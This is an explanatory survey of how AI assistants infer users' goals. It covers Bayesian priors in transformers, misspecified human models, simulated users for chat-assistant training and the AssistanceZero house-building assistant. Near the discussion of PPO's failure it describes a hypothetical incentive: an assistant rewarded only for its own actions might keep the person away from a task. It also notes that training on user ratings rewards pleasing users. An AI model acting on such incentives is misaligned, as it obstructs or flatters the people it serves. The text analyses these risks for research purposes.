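More recent work has extended the comparison to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) gave small transformers a secret code that pairs each of 20 symbols with another. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes, too many to memorize, so the network had to rule out the symbols already used and spread its probability evenly over the rest. On average, its uncertainty was within 0.003 bits of the exact value.

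In a second task, the hidden state kept changing according to given probabilities. A transformer came within 0.0001 bits of the exact answer on 20-step sequences, the length used in training, and within 0.03 bits on 50-step sequences. LSTMs had done well on the code, but here their average error was about 0.41 bits, no better than a plain network with neither memory nor attention. Their success in Mikulik and colleagues' tasks, where the hidden parameter stays fixed, did not extend to this task. When a user changes their mind halfway through a job, the assistant also has to track a hidden state that changes.

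*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) splits a transformer's error into the uncertainty that no predictor could remove and the gap between the network and the best predictor. It derives an upper limit on this gap that depends on the number and length of the training sequences. Closing the gap makes the network a better Bayesian, but only relative to its training mix. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, such a model "inherits the assumptions encoded by the pretraining mixture".

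### When the users differ from the training set

Suppose the network that assigns B a probability of 17% is deployed in an office where half the users want B. The same action now warrants a probability of 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or 64%. By the standard of its training, 17% is still the correct output. An output of 64% during training would have raised the average loss on that input from 0.45 to 0.93, and gradient descent would have pushed the output back towards 17%.

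More evidence repairs the error. Each further action of the same kind multiplies the odds of B by 1.8. Because the network's odds start nine times too low, it takes four more such actions to make up the difference.

In the meantime, the machine may fail to ask when it should. Suppose doing A is worth 10 to a user who wants A and −10 to one who wants B, and stopping to ask reduces the value by 2. If the probability of B is 17%, acting at once is worth about 6.7 and asking first about 6.3, so the machine acts. If it is 64%, acting is worth −2.9 and asking 1.6. So if the network puts B at 17% when the figure for the office's users is 64%, the machine will skip a question they needed it to ask, even if it reasons faultlessly from the network's belief.

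*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) reports this effect in a network that observes simulated agents in a small grid world and predicts their next move. Each agent had fixed probabilities for five actions. In the most predictable population, nearly every agent strongly favoured one action, while agents in the most random population mixed their actions. After an agent moves left once, Bayes' rule gives a 96% chance that it will do so again if it comes from the first population, and 25% if it comes from the second. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network on one population and tested it on another, its errors closely matched those of an exact Bayesian reasoner whose prior fitted the training population instead of the test population. The prior was over the agents' habits rather than their goals, but the mechanism is the same.

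### A goal that training left out

Including a goal at the wrong frequency in training is a less serious error than leaving it out. Suppose a user wants C, which no training user wanted, and takes ten actions that are each twice as likely under B as under A. The odds of B against A rise from 1:9 to 1,024:9, so the probability assigned to B reaches 99%. The probability assigned to C starts at zero and stays there however well C would explain the actions, because Bayes' rule can only multiply it.

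The next table compares this with a network trained on data in which one user in a thousand had goal C instead of B. Each action is assumed to be twice as likely under C as under B.

| Actions observed | Belief in B, if C never occurred in training | Belief in B, if C occurred once per 1,000 users | Belief in C, if it occurred once per 1,000 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 31% | 30% | 1.2% |
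| 5 | 78% | 62% | 20% |
| 10 | 99% | 9% | 91% |

After two actions, the two networks are almost indistinguishable. After ten, the second has nearly identified the user's goal, while the first is nearly certain of the wrong one. Watching the user for longer makes the first network's estimate worse, and at 99% confidence it has hardly any reason to ask the user what the goal is.

A real network may depart from this optimum, sometimes for the better. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, trained transformers to infer an unknown linear function from examples. Each function corresponds to a direction in ten-dimensional space, and training used only directions within a certain angle of a chosen pole. When that angle was below about 120°, the transformers did well only on functions from the training range. When it was larger,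 they did about equally well in every direction, even close to the opposite pole. An exact Bayesian with the same prior could not have done this, because it can only settle on the nearest direction that its prior allows.

This is encouraging for goals that vary continuously, where an unseen goal may resemble the seen ones. But the threshold moved to about 135° when the examples were noisy, and no theory predicts where it lies for the goals of real users. It also doesn't help a network that has outputs only for A and B, because that network cannot represent C.

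The derivation doesn't determine the network's output if the user does something that no A or B user would ever do. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero, and the output depends on how the network happens to generalize.

### What a builder can change

Judging by the table, the most direct remedy is to train on more kinds of goals. Even a very small share for C is enough if the user's behaviour is informative, but the network takes longer to identify any one goal when there are more of them. With 1,000 equally common goals and actions that are twice as likely under the true goal as under each of the others, it takes ten actions to reach even odds on the true goal, whereas with two goals the odds are even before the user acts.

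Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, proved a general limit of this type. After *T* observations, the main term in their error bound is proportional to log(1/P(θ))/*T*, so goals that are rare in training take longer to identify. They also trained transformers on task distributions with thinner or thicker tails. Thicker tails, which contain more of the unusual tasks, improved performance on tasks far from the usual ones and slightly reduced it on tasks close to them. The advantage disappeared when training contained few tasks, because a wide range of tasks takes more examples to learn.

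A builder who defines a wide range of goals may also fail to get a wide prior. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) drew a limited number of tasks from a broad distribution and trained transformers on them repeatedly. Some transformers behaved as if their prior was the broad distribution, and others as if it was the list of tasks they had seen. Fewer tasks and larger networks both favoured the list. With an intermediate number of tasks, a network started closer to the broad prior and narrowed to the list as training continued. Longer training can therefore leave a network unable to recognize goals it could have recognized earlier. Drawing a new goal for every episode avoids this, but it requires a program that can generate goals, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, because records of real users are limited.

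If the goals are all present but in the wrong proportions, the builder can change how often training samples each one. If the network outputs probabilities, the builder can also correct them after training, by multiplying each goal's probability by its new frequency divided by its old one and then rescaling. B gets 17% × 0.5/0.1 and A gets 83% × 0.5/0.9, which after rescaling gives B the correct 64%. The builder has to know both sets of frequencies, and people with the same goal have to behave alike in training and in use.

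The correction also magnifies small errors. If it raises the odds of a rare goal 500-fold, an output of 0.1% becomes 33% and one of 0.2% becomes 50%, although the difference between the two hardly affected the training loss. The correction also leaves C at zero, because multiplying zero odds by any factor still gives zero.

Reweighting can make an assistant more cautious as well as more accurate. Ortega and colleagues suggest sampling hypotheses according to how the network performs on them, which can make its strategy sensitive to risk. Developers could train an assistant more on the goals it serves badly. Its beliefs would then no longer match how common the goals are, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' result on the off-switch game implies that the extra caution would make it less useful.

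One set of proportions will not suit every office. *PriorGuide* (2025) notes that changing the prior of such a network traditionally means retraining it, and describes several methods that avoid this. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) trained a small transformer on many different priors and let it infer the current one from examples at the start of its input. Given 20 earlier datasets of 50 points each, the transformer closely matched an exact method that had the same information. An assistant could similarly infer an office's prior from records of previous users. The method needs longer inputs and a more varied training set, and has so far been tested on regression problems and temperature data, not on people's goals.

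Instructions in a prompt have a more limited effect. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Li and colleagues, 2025) treats a prompt as extra evidence, which can steer a network towards a task that had some probability in training. If a task had no probability in training and calls for substantially new behaviour, the paper concludes that developers may have to change the weights.

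The last option is to add a hypothesis that the user wants none of the listed goals. Like any other hypothesis, it needs a human model, and the simplest one makes every action equally likely. With four possible actions, each has probability 0.25 under "none of these". Suppose this hypothesis starts at 1%. If the user's ten actions each have probability 0.1 under B and 0.05 under A, it rises to 99.9%. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4, it falls to about one in a million, even though the actions are twice as likely under B as under A in both cases. The hypothesis gains probability only when the user's behaviour fits none of the listed goals, so it won't help with a C user who acts much like a B user. It also gains probability when someone with a listed goal is clumsy, so the assistant will sometimes ask for no good reason. To teach the hypothesis to a network, the builder has to supply examples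 of unlisted goals, and the network may learn to recognize only goals like those.

### Finding a bad prior in tests

The usual test, on users set aside from the training data, does not detect any of this because those users have the same mix of goals as the users in training. The network that gives B 17% is perfectly calibrated on them.

If training included inputs in which the user has not yet acted, a developer can check the prior most quickly by running the network on such an input. The output is the network's prior, and the developer can compare its 90% and 10% with what is known about the intended users. If the assistant outputs only actions, its first move gives a rough indication of the prior.

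A better test uses people from the intended population whose goals the developer knows, and records the network's belief after each action. If a goal had the wrong frequency in training, the harm is greatest at the start and fades as evidence comes in. If a goal was missing from training, the network can keep growing more confident in a wrong answer. Averaging over all users and time steps can hide both patterns, especially if C users are rare.

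Developers can also test for the second failure by leaving a known goal out of training and then simulating users who have it. If the network becomes more confident in some other goal as it observes more of their behavior, it will probably do the same with users whose goals the developers didn't think to include.

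## Learning a model of how people act on their goals

Even an assistant with a perfect prior over people's goals can misread its users, because it relies on a model of how people act to infer goals from actions. If that model is wrong, watching a person for longer can make its beliefs about their goals less accurate.

*Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person on a grid who walks to a reward at the bottom and ignores another at the top. A nearly rational person would do this only if the top reward was not much larger than the bottom one. But a short-sighted person who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't notice the top reward, so their walk is no evidence of how much they would like it. A machine that assumes they are nearly rational will infer that they place little value on it. In these simulations, assuming near-rationality made inferring goals far less accurate than the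 irrationality itself did. When the machine had a correct model of the person's irrationality, that irrationality sometimes even made their goals easier to infer.

A builder might therefore hope to learn people's flaws and their goals together, by watching them for long enough.

### Why behaviour alone cannot supply the model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this can't work without further assumptions. They split a person into a goal and a planner. The planner is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including every bias and mistake. A goal and planner fit the evidence if together they produce exactly what the person does. The machine is given a full description of what the person would do in every situation, so the difficulty doesn't come from a shortage of data.

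Consider someone in the office-supplies game who always makes paperclips. All of these pairs fit:

- The person wants paperclips and plans well.
- The person wants staples and reliably does the opposite of what would get them.
- The person wants nothing and makes paperclips whatever the circumstances.
- The person's only goal is to make exactly these movements, and they always take the action with the best immediate reward.

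Any goal fits any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the goal and produces that behaviour. Whatever a machine does without knowing which goal is right, there is a goal under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could lose.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they argue that this favours the wrong pairs:

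1. Every pair that fits contains a full description of the behaviour, since applying the planner to the goal produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour.
2. A few extra lines of code turn a description of the behaviour into "does this regardless of the goal" or "has the goal of doing exactly this". These absurd pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. A sensible pair needs more. It has to state, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay for something, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine.

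Simplicity doesn't separate the sensible pair from its mirror image either, because negating both the goal and the planner adds almost nothing to the program's length. The third step is a conjecture, supported by how much people disagree about what counts as rational. The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair is very short. But nobody knows how to choose that language without already knowing which pair is sensible.

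People often agree when they judge what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about goals and rationality that they didn't learn from observation alone. A machine needs such assumptions too, even if it is a large neural network. If its training data pair behaviour with goals, the assumptions came from whoever labelled the behaviour with those goals.

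### How wrong the human model can be

No model of how people act will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one leads to a nearly correct goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied this for the three standard models. The first assumes perfect rationality. The second is the Boltzmann model that Fern and colleagues also used, in which better actions are exponentially more likely. The third assumes that people maximize reward while keeping their actions as varied as possible. The first model tolerates no error. The other two tolerate several kinds, but none of the three tolerates even a slight error about how much the person discounts the future or about how actions change the world.

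The problem with discounting comes from rewards that cancel out. Suppose a person values a reward one step away at 0.9 of its present value, and their goal includes a gain of 1,000 for entering a room and a loss of about 1,111 (1,000 ÷ 0.9) for leaving it at the next step. The two cancel, so the person behaves as if neither existed. A machine that uses a discount factor of 0.91 would count the same visit as a loss of about 11. If both amounts were a thousand times larger, the person would behave the same way, but the machine would count a loss of about 11,000, which could outweigh everything else the person cares about. Nobody can tell from the person's behaviour whether such rewards are part of the goal. Skalse and Abate proved that, however small the difference between the two discount factors, the error in the inferred goal can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

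They also found that an inferred goal may fail in a new environment even when the human model is exactly right. This is a problem for an assistant, which is useful largely because it can do things the person can't.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They too found a bad case, in which a tiny change to the person's behaviour leads to a very large error in the inferred goal. But the change has to fall on exactly the actions that the machine happened to record, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a further condition, they proved that

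average squared error in the goal ≤ (2/*c*) × average divergence between the model and the person,

where *c* measures how sharply the probabilities of actions depend on the goal. Halving the error in the human model then halves the limit on the error in the goal. The condition roughly requires that an action which loses appeal as the goal changes in one direction doesn't regain it further along. Many simulated biases satisfied it, although Hong and colleagues also give a simple navigation task that doesn't. Small modelling errors did little harm in their tests on grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including one with recorded human play.

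The two results differ mainly because Hong and colleagues assume that only one goal fits the data best, which excludes rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate reply that this assumption fails in most real cases. The assumption is more plausible for a narrow assistant. In Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game, the reward formula is fixed and only the house plan is unknown, so a player's goal can't contain hidden rewards that cancel out. For an assistant that has to infer what someone values in general, the pessimistic result seems the better guide.

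Builders can make the human model more realistic by adding known biases, but *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier corrections of this kind assume a person behaves the same way throughout. Someone new to a task improves with practice, and a machine with a fixed human model may mistake that improvement for a change of goal.

### Eight models of a Minecraft player

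Laidlaw and colleagues compared three ways of building a human model. The first was to train networks to build a known house for reward. They trained one network with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, which they set up to approximate Boltzmann rationality, and another with AlphaZero, which also searches ahead through possible moves.

The second method was imitation. Five people built houses in 18 recorded sessions, nine alone and nine with an experienced player as assistant. The researchers trained three networks to predict the builders' actions: one on the solo sessions, one on the assisted sessions and one on both.

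The third, piKL, combines imitation with planning. It searches ahead for actions that bring the house closer to completion, but an imitation network guides the search towards moves a person is likely to make. There is one piKL model for each imitation network.

The prediction error in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the person's actual next action, so lower is better. The last two columns show how much of a house each model completed when building alone.

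| Human model | Error, people building alone | Error, people with an assistant | Built after 5 minutes | Built after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation, solo sessions | 2.11 | 2.15 | 13% | 58% |
| Imitation, assisted sessions | 2.13 | 2.06 | 18% | 71% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| piKL, solo sessions | 2.18 | 2.37 | 40% | 82% |
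| piKL, assisted sessions | 2.25 | 2.29 | 42% | 92% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

If the logarithms are natural, as is usual in machine learning, an error of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's next action a probability of about 15%. The PPO model typically gave it about 1 in 200,000, which is worse than giving equal probability to each of the game's about 20,000 actions. In the first five minutes, both reward-trained models also build more than twice as fast as people do. An assistant that expected people to be this efficient would draw strong conclusions about their goals from every detour.

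The imitation networks, by contrast, predict single actions well but build slowly, apparently because small errors accumulate and take them into situations that no recorded player was in. Planning corrects the slow pace. The piKL model trained on all sessions predicts slightly less well than the imitation network it is based on, but builds at almost exactly the human pace.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained an assistant with each of the eight models, using their algorithm AssistanceZero, and tested each assistant with the other seven. The piKL models produced the best assistants overall, and the researchers chose the one based on all sessions, although plain imitation had the lowest prediction error.

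The game's definition assumes that a person's next action depends only on the goal and the present state. In practice, an imitation network with a memory of earlier moves predicted people's actions better. Such a network can also infer the current player's skill, which a single fixed rule can't do.

The researchers could learn a human model from so little data because they had assigned the goals. Each player saw the house as a transparent blueprint, so the researchers knew the goal behind every recorded action and Armstrong and Mindermann's problem didn't arise. This method assumes that players adopt the goal they are given, and that people pursue their own goals the same way they pursue assigned ones. A person designing their own house might change their mind halfway through, which someone copying a blueprint has no reason to do.

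### Simulated users for chat assistants

Developers who train chat assistants on multi-turn conversations usually have a language model play the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested how much the choice of simulated user matters for real users.

Their training set-up closely resembles an assistance game. They took real conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had a language model summarize what each user was trying to achieve. In training, the simulated user was given this intent, but the assistant wasn't. Each conversation ran for up to five rounds, and then two other language models, also given the intent, scored it. Reinforcement learning adjusted the assistant to raise the score. Only the simulated user varied.

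Suh and colleagues compared four simulated users, all built from the same 14-billion-parameter model. The simplest was the model told to role-play a user. The second began with a real user's opening message, and the third added a personality trait, such as impatience. For the fourth, they trained the model further on real WildChat users' messages.

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Participants chose a topic from a list and talked to two unnamed assistants side by side for at least five turns, picking the better response each time. At least 90 people judged each pair of assistants.

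- The assistant trained with the simplest role-playing user won 50.6% of comparisons against the untrained assistant (95% interval 46.5 to 54.9), so people could hardly tell that it had been through training.
- The assistant trained with the simulator fitted to real users won 58.1% against the untrained assistant (54.3 to 61.8).
- It won 57.3% against the assistant trained with the role-playing user (53.4 to 61.1).

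Suh and colleagues attribute the problem to the role-playing model, which is cooperative and writes well-organized messages. Real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, so an assistant trained with the model gets little practice handling such behavior.

This did not show in its training scores. The next table gives the assistants' scores on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users with a checklist for each, and the scores out of 100 that the judges gave them in conversations with two of the simulated users.

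| Simulated user in training | WildBench checklist items met | Score with simplest role-playing user | Score with simulator fitted to real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Simplest role-playing | 53.6% | 88.5 | 72.9 |
| Role-playing with real opening | 56.6% | 87.6 | 78.2 |
| Role-playing with personality | 57.7% | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| Fitted to real users | 61.5% | 88.7 | 82.5 |

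All four trained assistants look about equally good with the simplest role-playing user, but differences appear when the user changes. Testing with different users is therefore an easy way for developers to find an assistant that has adapted to its simulator. The differences also appeared with a simulator fitted to later conversations with other chatbots, where the assistant trained with the first fitted simulator scored highest, at 82.8, and the runner-up scored 76.8.

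A larger role-playing model didn't help significantly, but enlarging the fitted simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters raised the share of checklist items met from 60.7% to 64.8%. Greater capability apparently makes a model write more fluently as a user, but not more like a typical user unless it has real users to learn from.

A 58% win rate is a modest improvement, obtained with small assistants (3 billion parameters) on writing tasks. On WildBench, the advantage was largest in creative writing and disappeared in mathematics and coding. The study measured which responses people preferred, not whether the assistant had worked out what they wanted. Its strongest result is the comparison between simulators, because the training was otherwise identical.

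In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user that also writes down what it thinks of each response and rates it from 1 to 5. The assistant can train on these ratings without a separate judge. On WildBench, a small assistant met 29% of checklist items before training. This rose to 39.8% after training with a role-playing user and a judge, 40.6% with a user fitted to real conversations and a judge, and 41.4% with the new simulator's own ratings. The order agrees with Suh and colleagues', but nearly all of the gain came from training with any simulated user, and a language model did the scoring. The clearest benefit is that training on the simulator's ratings takes less than half the computing power.

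This is a questionable trade for an assistance game, because a judge given the hidden intent can mark down an answer that only looks helpful, whereas training on the user's rating rewards the assistant for pleasing the user, as in RLHF. The thoughts in the training data also came from another language model, Gemini, which inferred them from what real users wrote. Both studies therefore rely on a language model's interpretation of people for the assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be unavoidable.

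### Reading actions as messages

People behave differently when they know that someone is trying to help them, and a human model may or may not account for this. In the block-stacking example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, the robot and the person each had one block left to place. The first shape needed both blocks at the side, while the second needed one at the side and one on top. The robot that ignored how people change their behavior when they know they are being helped built the wrong shape.

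The same failure occurs over a wide range of priors. If a robot reads actions literally, as if the person were working alone, and has a prior of *b* for the first shape, its belief in that shape after seeing a block at the side is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2) = 2*b*/(1 + *b*).

This is above one half only if *b* is above one third. With a prior of 0.2 the belief reaches 0.33, and with 0.1 it's 0.18, so in both cases the robot puts the last block on top and builds the wrong shape. The person can't prevent this by being more careful, because the formula assumes that they never make a mistake. In a longer task they could supply more evidence, but here the robot's next block is the last.

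The limit disappears if the robot expects the person to choose their action with the robot in mind. The reasoning goes as follows, with one point for each correct block, minus one for each wrong block, and a prior of 0.3:

1. Imagine a robot that reads actions literally and is a little erratic in its choices.
2. Someone who wants the second shape could start with either block. After a block at the side, the imagined robot remains unsure, and the pair can expect about 1.1 points. After a block on top, it has no doubt about the shape, and they can expect about 1.8.
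3. Such a person will therefore put their block on top, so only someone who wants the first shape will put it at the side.
4. The real robot expects people to reason like this. When it sees a block at the side, its belief in the first shape goes to 1, whatever the prior was, as long as it wasn't zero.

The person loses nothing by signalling, because both blocks were equally good starts on the second shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that this single round of reasoning is optimal whenever every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. Few tasks meet these conditions. For example, one action can't identify one of 10⁴⁰⁰ houses.

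The objection is that real people may not be signalling. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that a robot that looks for signals from people who send none never does better than a robot that misses signals from people who do send them. The block example, again with a prior of 0.3, gives these average scores:

| | People who act as if alone | People who signal |
|---|---|---|
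| Robot reads actions literally | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Robot reads actions as signals | 1.3 | 2.0 |

Here, looking for signals will probably help the robot, since it helps if more than one person in seven sends them. With a prior of 0.1, it helps only if more than 78% do, because the robot then misreads many people who want the second shape and happen to start at the side.

Milli and Dragan also tested the two readings on data from 60 people, who walked across coloured tiles to a goal. Each of three colours was either safe or lost the walker points, and the robot had to infer which. Some people walked only for their own points, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would share in the learner's points. Reading the first group's walks as signals gave the worst results. Even with the people trying to teach, the robot that read walks literally did slightly better, though not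 significantly, probably because people differ in how much they signal.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a robot that looks for signals gives people more control, no matter how accurate its human model is. In the block example, this is true for anyone who wants the first shape, because the literal robot never builds it. But they gain that control only if they know how the robot will interpret a block at the side. Developers could reduce the guesswork by recording people working with an assistant, as Laidlaw and colleagues did in half of their sessions, so that the human model learns the signals people actually send.

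Milli and Dragan found that a model can predict people's actions better and still lead to worse guesses about their goals, so a low prediction error doesn't show whether the learning has succeeded. A model might, for instance, become very good at predicting steps that everyone takes whatever their goal, while misjudging the few that reveal it. Their model of people who teach predicted actions fairly well, but letting the robot estimate how much each person was signalling didn't improve its inferences. A more direct test is to give new people known goals, hide the goals from the assistant, and count how often it infers the right one.

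## Training an assistant network on the game

Once developers have goals to sample and a model of the person, they can train the assistant by having it play the game for the shared reward.

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019) trained two networks together, a principal and an assistant, to collect objects on a 5 × 5 grid. The grid held ten objects of two kinds, and only the principal was told which kind to collect. Both players gained a point for each correct object and lost a point for each wrong one, and a game lasted ten steps. The pair averaged 4.6 points, compared with 4.0 for a principal trained to play alone and 4.9 when the assistant was also told which kind to collect. An assistant without memory never collected any objects.

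In one version, the assistants learned to ask questions without being programmed to. Each player could see only the neighbouring squares, and the researchers told the assistant the goal in half the games, so the principal couldn't know whether the assistant needed help. An assistant that didn't know the goal asked for it by moving to where the principal could see it. The principal then walked until it saw the object, and took one more step towards it only if the pair should collect it.

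Ten people then took the principal's place on the larger grid. They averaged 4.2 points with an assistant and 3.8 alone. In 12% of games, the assistant went for the wrong kind of object. In the other games, the person and assistant scored 4.7, about as much as two networks that had trained together. The lower overall average therefore came from the assistant misreading people, probably because the networks had developed conventions that people didn't share.

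### The house-building game as a problem for one agent

Laidlaw and colleagues avoided this by fitting the human model to recordings of players and then keeping it fixed. Their game takes place in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. On each turn a player can wait, move, place a block or break one. A correct placement or removal earns a point and a wrong one generally loses a point, whoever makes it. The players can't talk, so the assistant has to infer the house plan from how the person builds.

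When the human model is fixed, the simulated person becomes part of the environment, as in Fern and colleagues' version of the game. Rohin Shah, Russell and others proved in 2020 that finding the best assistant for such a person is equivalent to solving a problem with a single agent in a partly hidden world. Here the hidden part is the plan. Developers can use any reinforcement-learning method designed for such problems.

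An assistant trained with a model of the human learns to be the best partner for that model, which may not make it the best partner for people. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-stacking example, the literal robot responded optimally to its human model but still built the wrong shape.

### Why standard reinforcement learning failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO. It can easily learn to build a house when it sees the plan, but it learned almost nothing useful when the plan was hidden.

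Early in training, the assistant predicts poorly what the person is building, so most of the blocks it places are wrong. If a block has a 40% chance of being right, placing it earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 points on average, while waiting earns 0. The assistant therefore learns to wait before it learns to infer what the person is building from their actions. The shared reward also includes the points the simulated person earns, which makes it harder to tell which of the assistant's actions helped.

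The researchers got slightly better results by removing the network's memory, rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, and adding a training term that encouraged it to place the right type of block. With all three changes, the assistant built 7.2% of the house.

However, the changed reward no longer defines an assistance game, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous. Suppose one block is missing and either player could place it. Under the shared reward, the assistant earns a point whoever places it. If the assistant is rewarded only for its own actions, it earns the point only by placing the block itself, so it has a reason to keep the person away from the block. They raise this as a possible incentive, not as behaviour they observed.

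### Four predictions and a search

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, extends the chess and Go program AlphaZero, whose search needs to know what each move leads to and how good the result is. In an assistance game both depend on the hidden goal, so AssistanceZero trains a network to predict what is missing. The network reads the history of play and has four outputs:

- **Policy:** a probability for each action the assistant could take next.
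- **Value:** the total reward it expects from here on.
- **Goal:** for every location, the probability that the plan has each type of block there, or air.
- **Human action:** a probability for each action the person might take next.

The goal output is a simplified belief about θ because it treats each location separately. If the roof is equally likely to be at the fourth or fifth level, the network can assign a 50% probability to a roof block at each level, but it can't express that the roof is at exactly one of them. These separate probabilities are enough to calculate the expected reward for a single block, since the total reward is a sum over blocks.

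The search then simulates possible continuations of the game:

1. It chooses the assistant action *a* with the highest value of Q(*a*) + *c* · π(*a*) · √N / (1 + N(*a*)). Q(*a*) is the average result of trying *a* so far, π(*a*) is its probability under the policy output, N(*a*) is how often the search has tried it, and N is the total number of tries. The constant *c* sets how much the search favours actions that the policy recommends but that it has seldom tried.
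2. It draws a response from the human-action output and uses the rules of the game to work out the new state.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the goal output, R̂ = Σ_θ *p*(θ | *h*′) · R(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), where *h*′ is the history including the simulated actions.
4. It continues until it reaches a new position, uses the value output to estimate the remaining reward, and updates Q for the actions that led there.

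After 100 rounds of this in training, or 20 in tests, the assistant favours the actions that the search tried most often.

The network updates the goal output after every simulated response, so the search can assign a higher value to waiting than to acting immediately. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a stone block belongs in a certain spot, and the person's next action will show whether it does. Placing the block now is worth −0.2. The game discounts rewards by 5% per step, so waiting and then placing the block only if it belongs is worth 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. This is the same value-of-information reasoning as in the off-switch result, applied to the network's learned predictions.

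### The loss, term by term

Training alternates between playing games with the search and adjusting the network to reduce a weighted sum of five terms.

| Term | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Disagreement between the policy output and the search's choices | 1 |
| Value | The squared difference between predicted and actual future reward | 0.01 |
| Goal | A low probability for the true plan (−log *p*(θ)) | 3 |
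| Earlier goal | Moving away from the goal prediction the network made during the game | Rises from 0 to 30 |
| Human action | A low probability for what the simulated person did next (−log *p*(*a*ᴴ)) | 1 |

The goal term is the log loss that favours Bayes' rule, with the training houses as the prior and the simulated person's habits as the human model. The training program can calculate this loss because it chose the plan. The "earlier goal" term keeps the network from overfitting to the most recent training houses. In a small test, the assistant's share of the building fell from about 25% to 18% without this term, though each figure had a margin of about five points.

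Learning to predict the goal was not enough by itself. When Laidlaw and colleagues added goal prediction to their best PPO assistant, its share fell from 7.2% to 2.8%. AssistanceZero also gives the network a worked-out choice to imitate at each step, a much clearer signal than the total reward.

### Results with simulated and real people

The researchers tested the assistants on houses they had kept out of training. The simulated person in these tests was the imitation network trained on all the recorded sessions.

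| Assistant | House completed | Person's placements and removals | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, standard | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, with all changes | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero, no search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

The results were similar with piKL, the human model the researchers chose for their final assistant. The simulated person's actions fell from 245 to 179, and the assistant built 26% of the house. The researchers also trained another assistant in two stages, first to predict the simulated person's actions without seeing the plan and then to imitate a human expert assistant. This assistant built only 2.9% of the house.

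Sixteen people then took part in a study. Each had a different house to build, and built it once for practice and then four times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant, and with an experienced human player. The order of these four varied, and nobody told the participants which assistant they had. Only the participants could see the plan of the house.

Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when working alone. In one recorded example on Laidlaw and colleagues' project page, the assistant had built the walls one block too high. When the participant broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant helped remove the rest.

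This is good evidence that training on the game can produce a useful assistant, but weaker evidence that it works better than RLHF, because the study included no assistant trained with full RLHF. The researchers explain that raters would struggle to judge single moves, such as whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

### What the network learned without the search

AssistanceZero resembles a modular design when its search is running, because hand-written code calculates expected rewards from a belief that developers can read. Without the search, the policy output chooses every action, as in an end-to-end design. The assistant was equally helpful in both cases, so a network's weights can hold a good strategy for a game with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, although this network needed the search during training to learn it.

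It is less clear whether the weights also hold the game's objective. The policy output learned by copying the search. It shares most of its layers with the goal output but doesn't take the goal output as an input. It may rely on the same information about the plan, or on habits that usually lead to the same moves. An assistant without a memory contributed about nothing, so the history of play clearly matters, but this doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities because habits can also depend on history.

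Even in the version with search, the choice of action depends heavily on the policy output. Twenty rounds of search can try at most twenty different actions in the current position, and the policy output strongly influences which ones. Developers could find that the goal output shows the right house and still not know whether the assistant acts on it.

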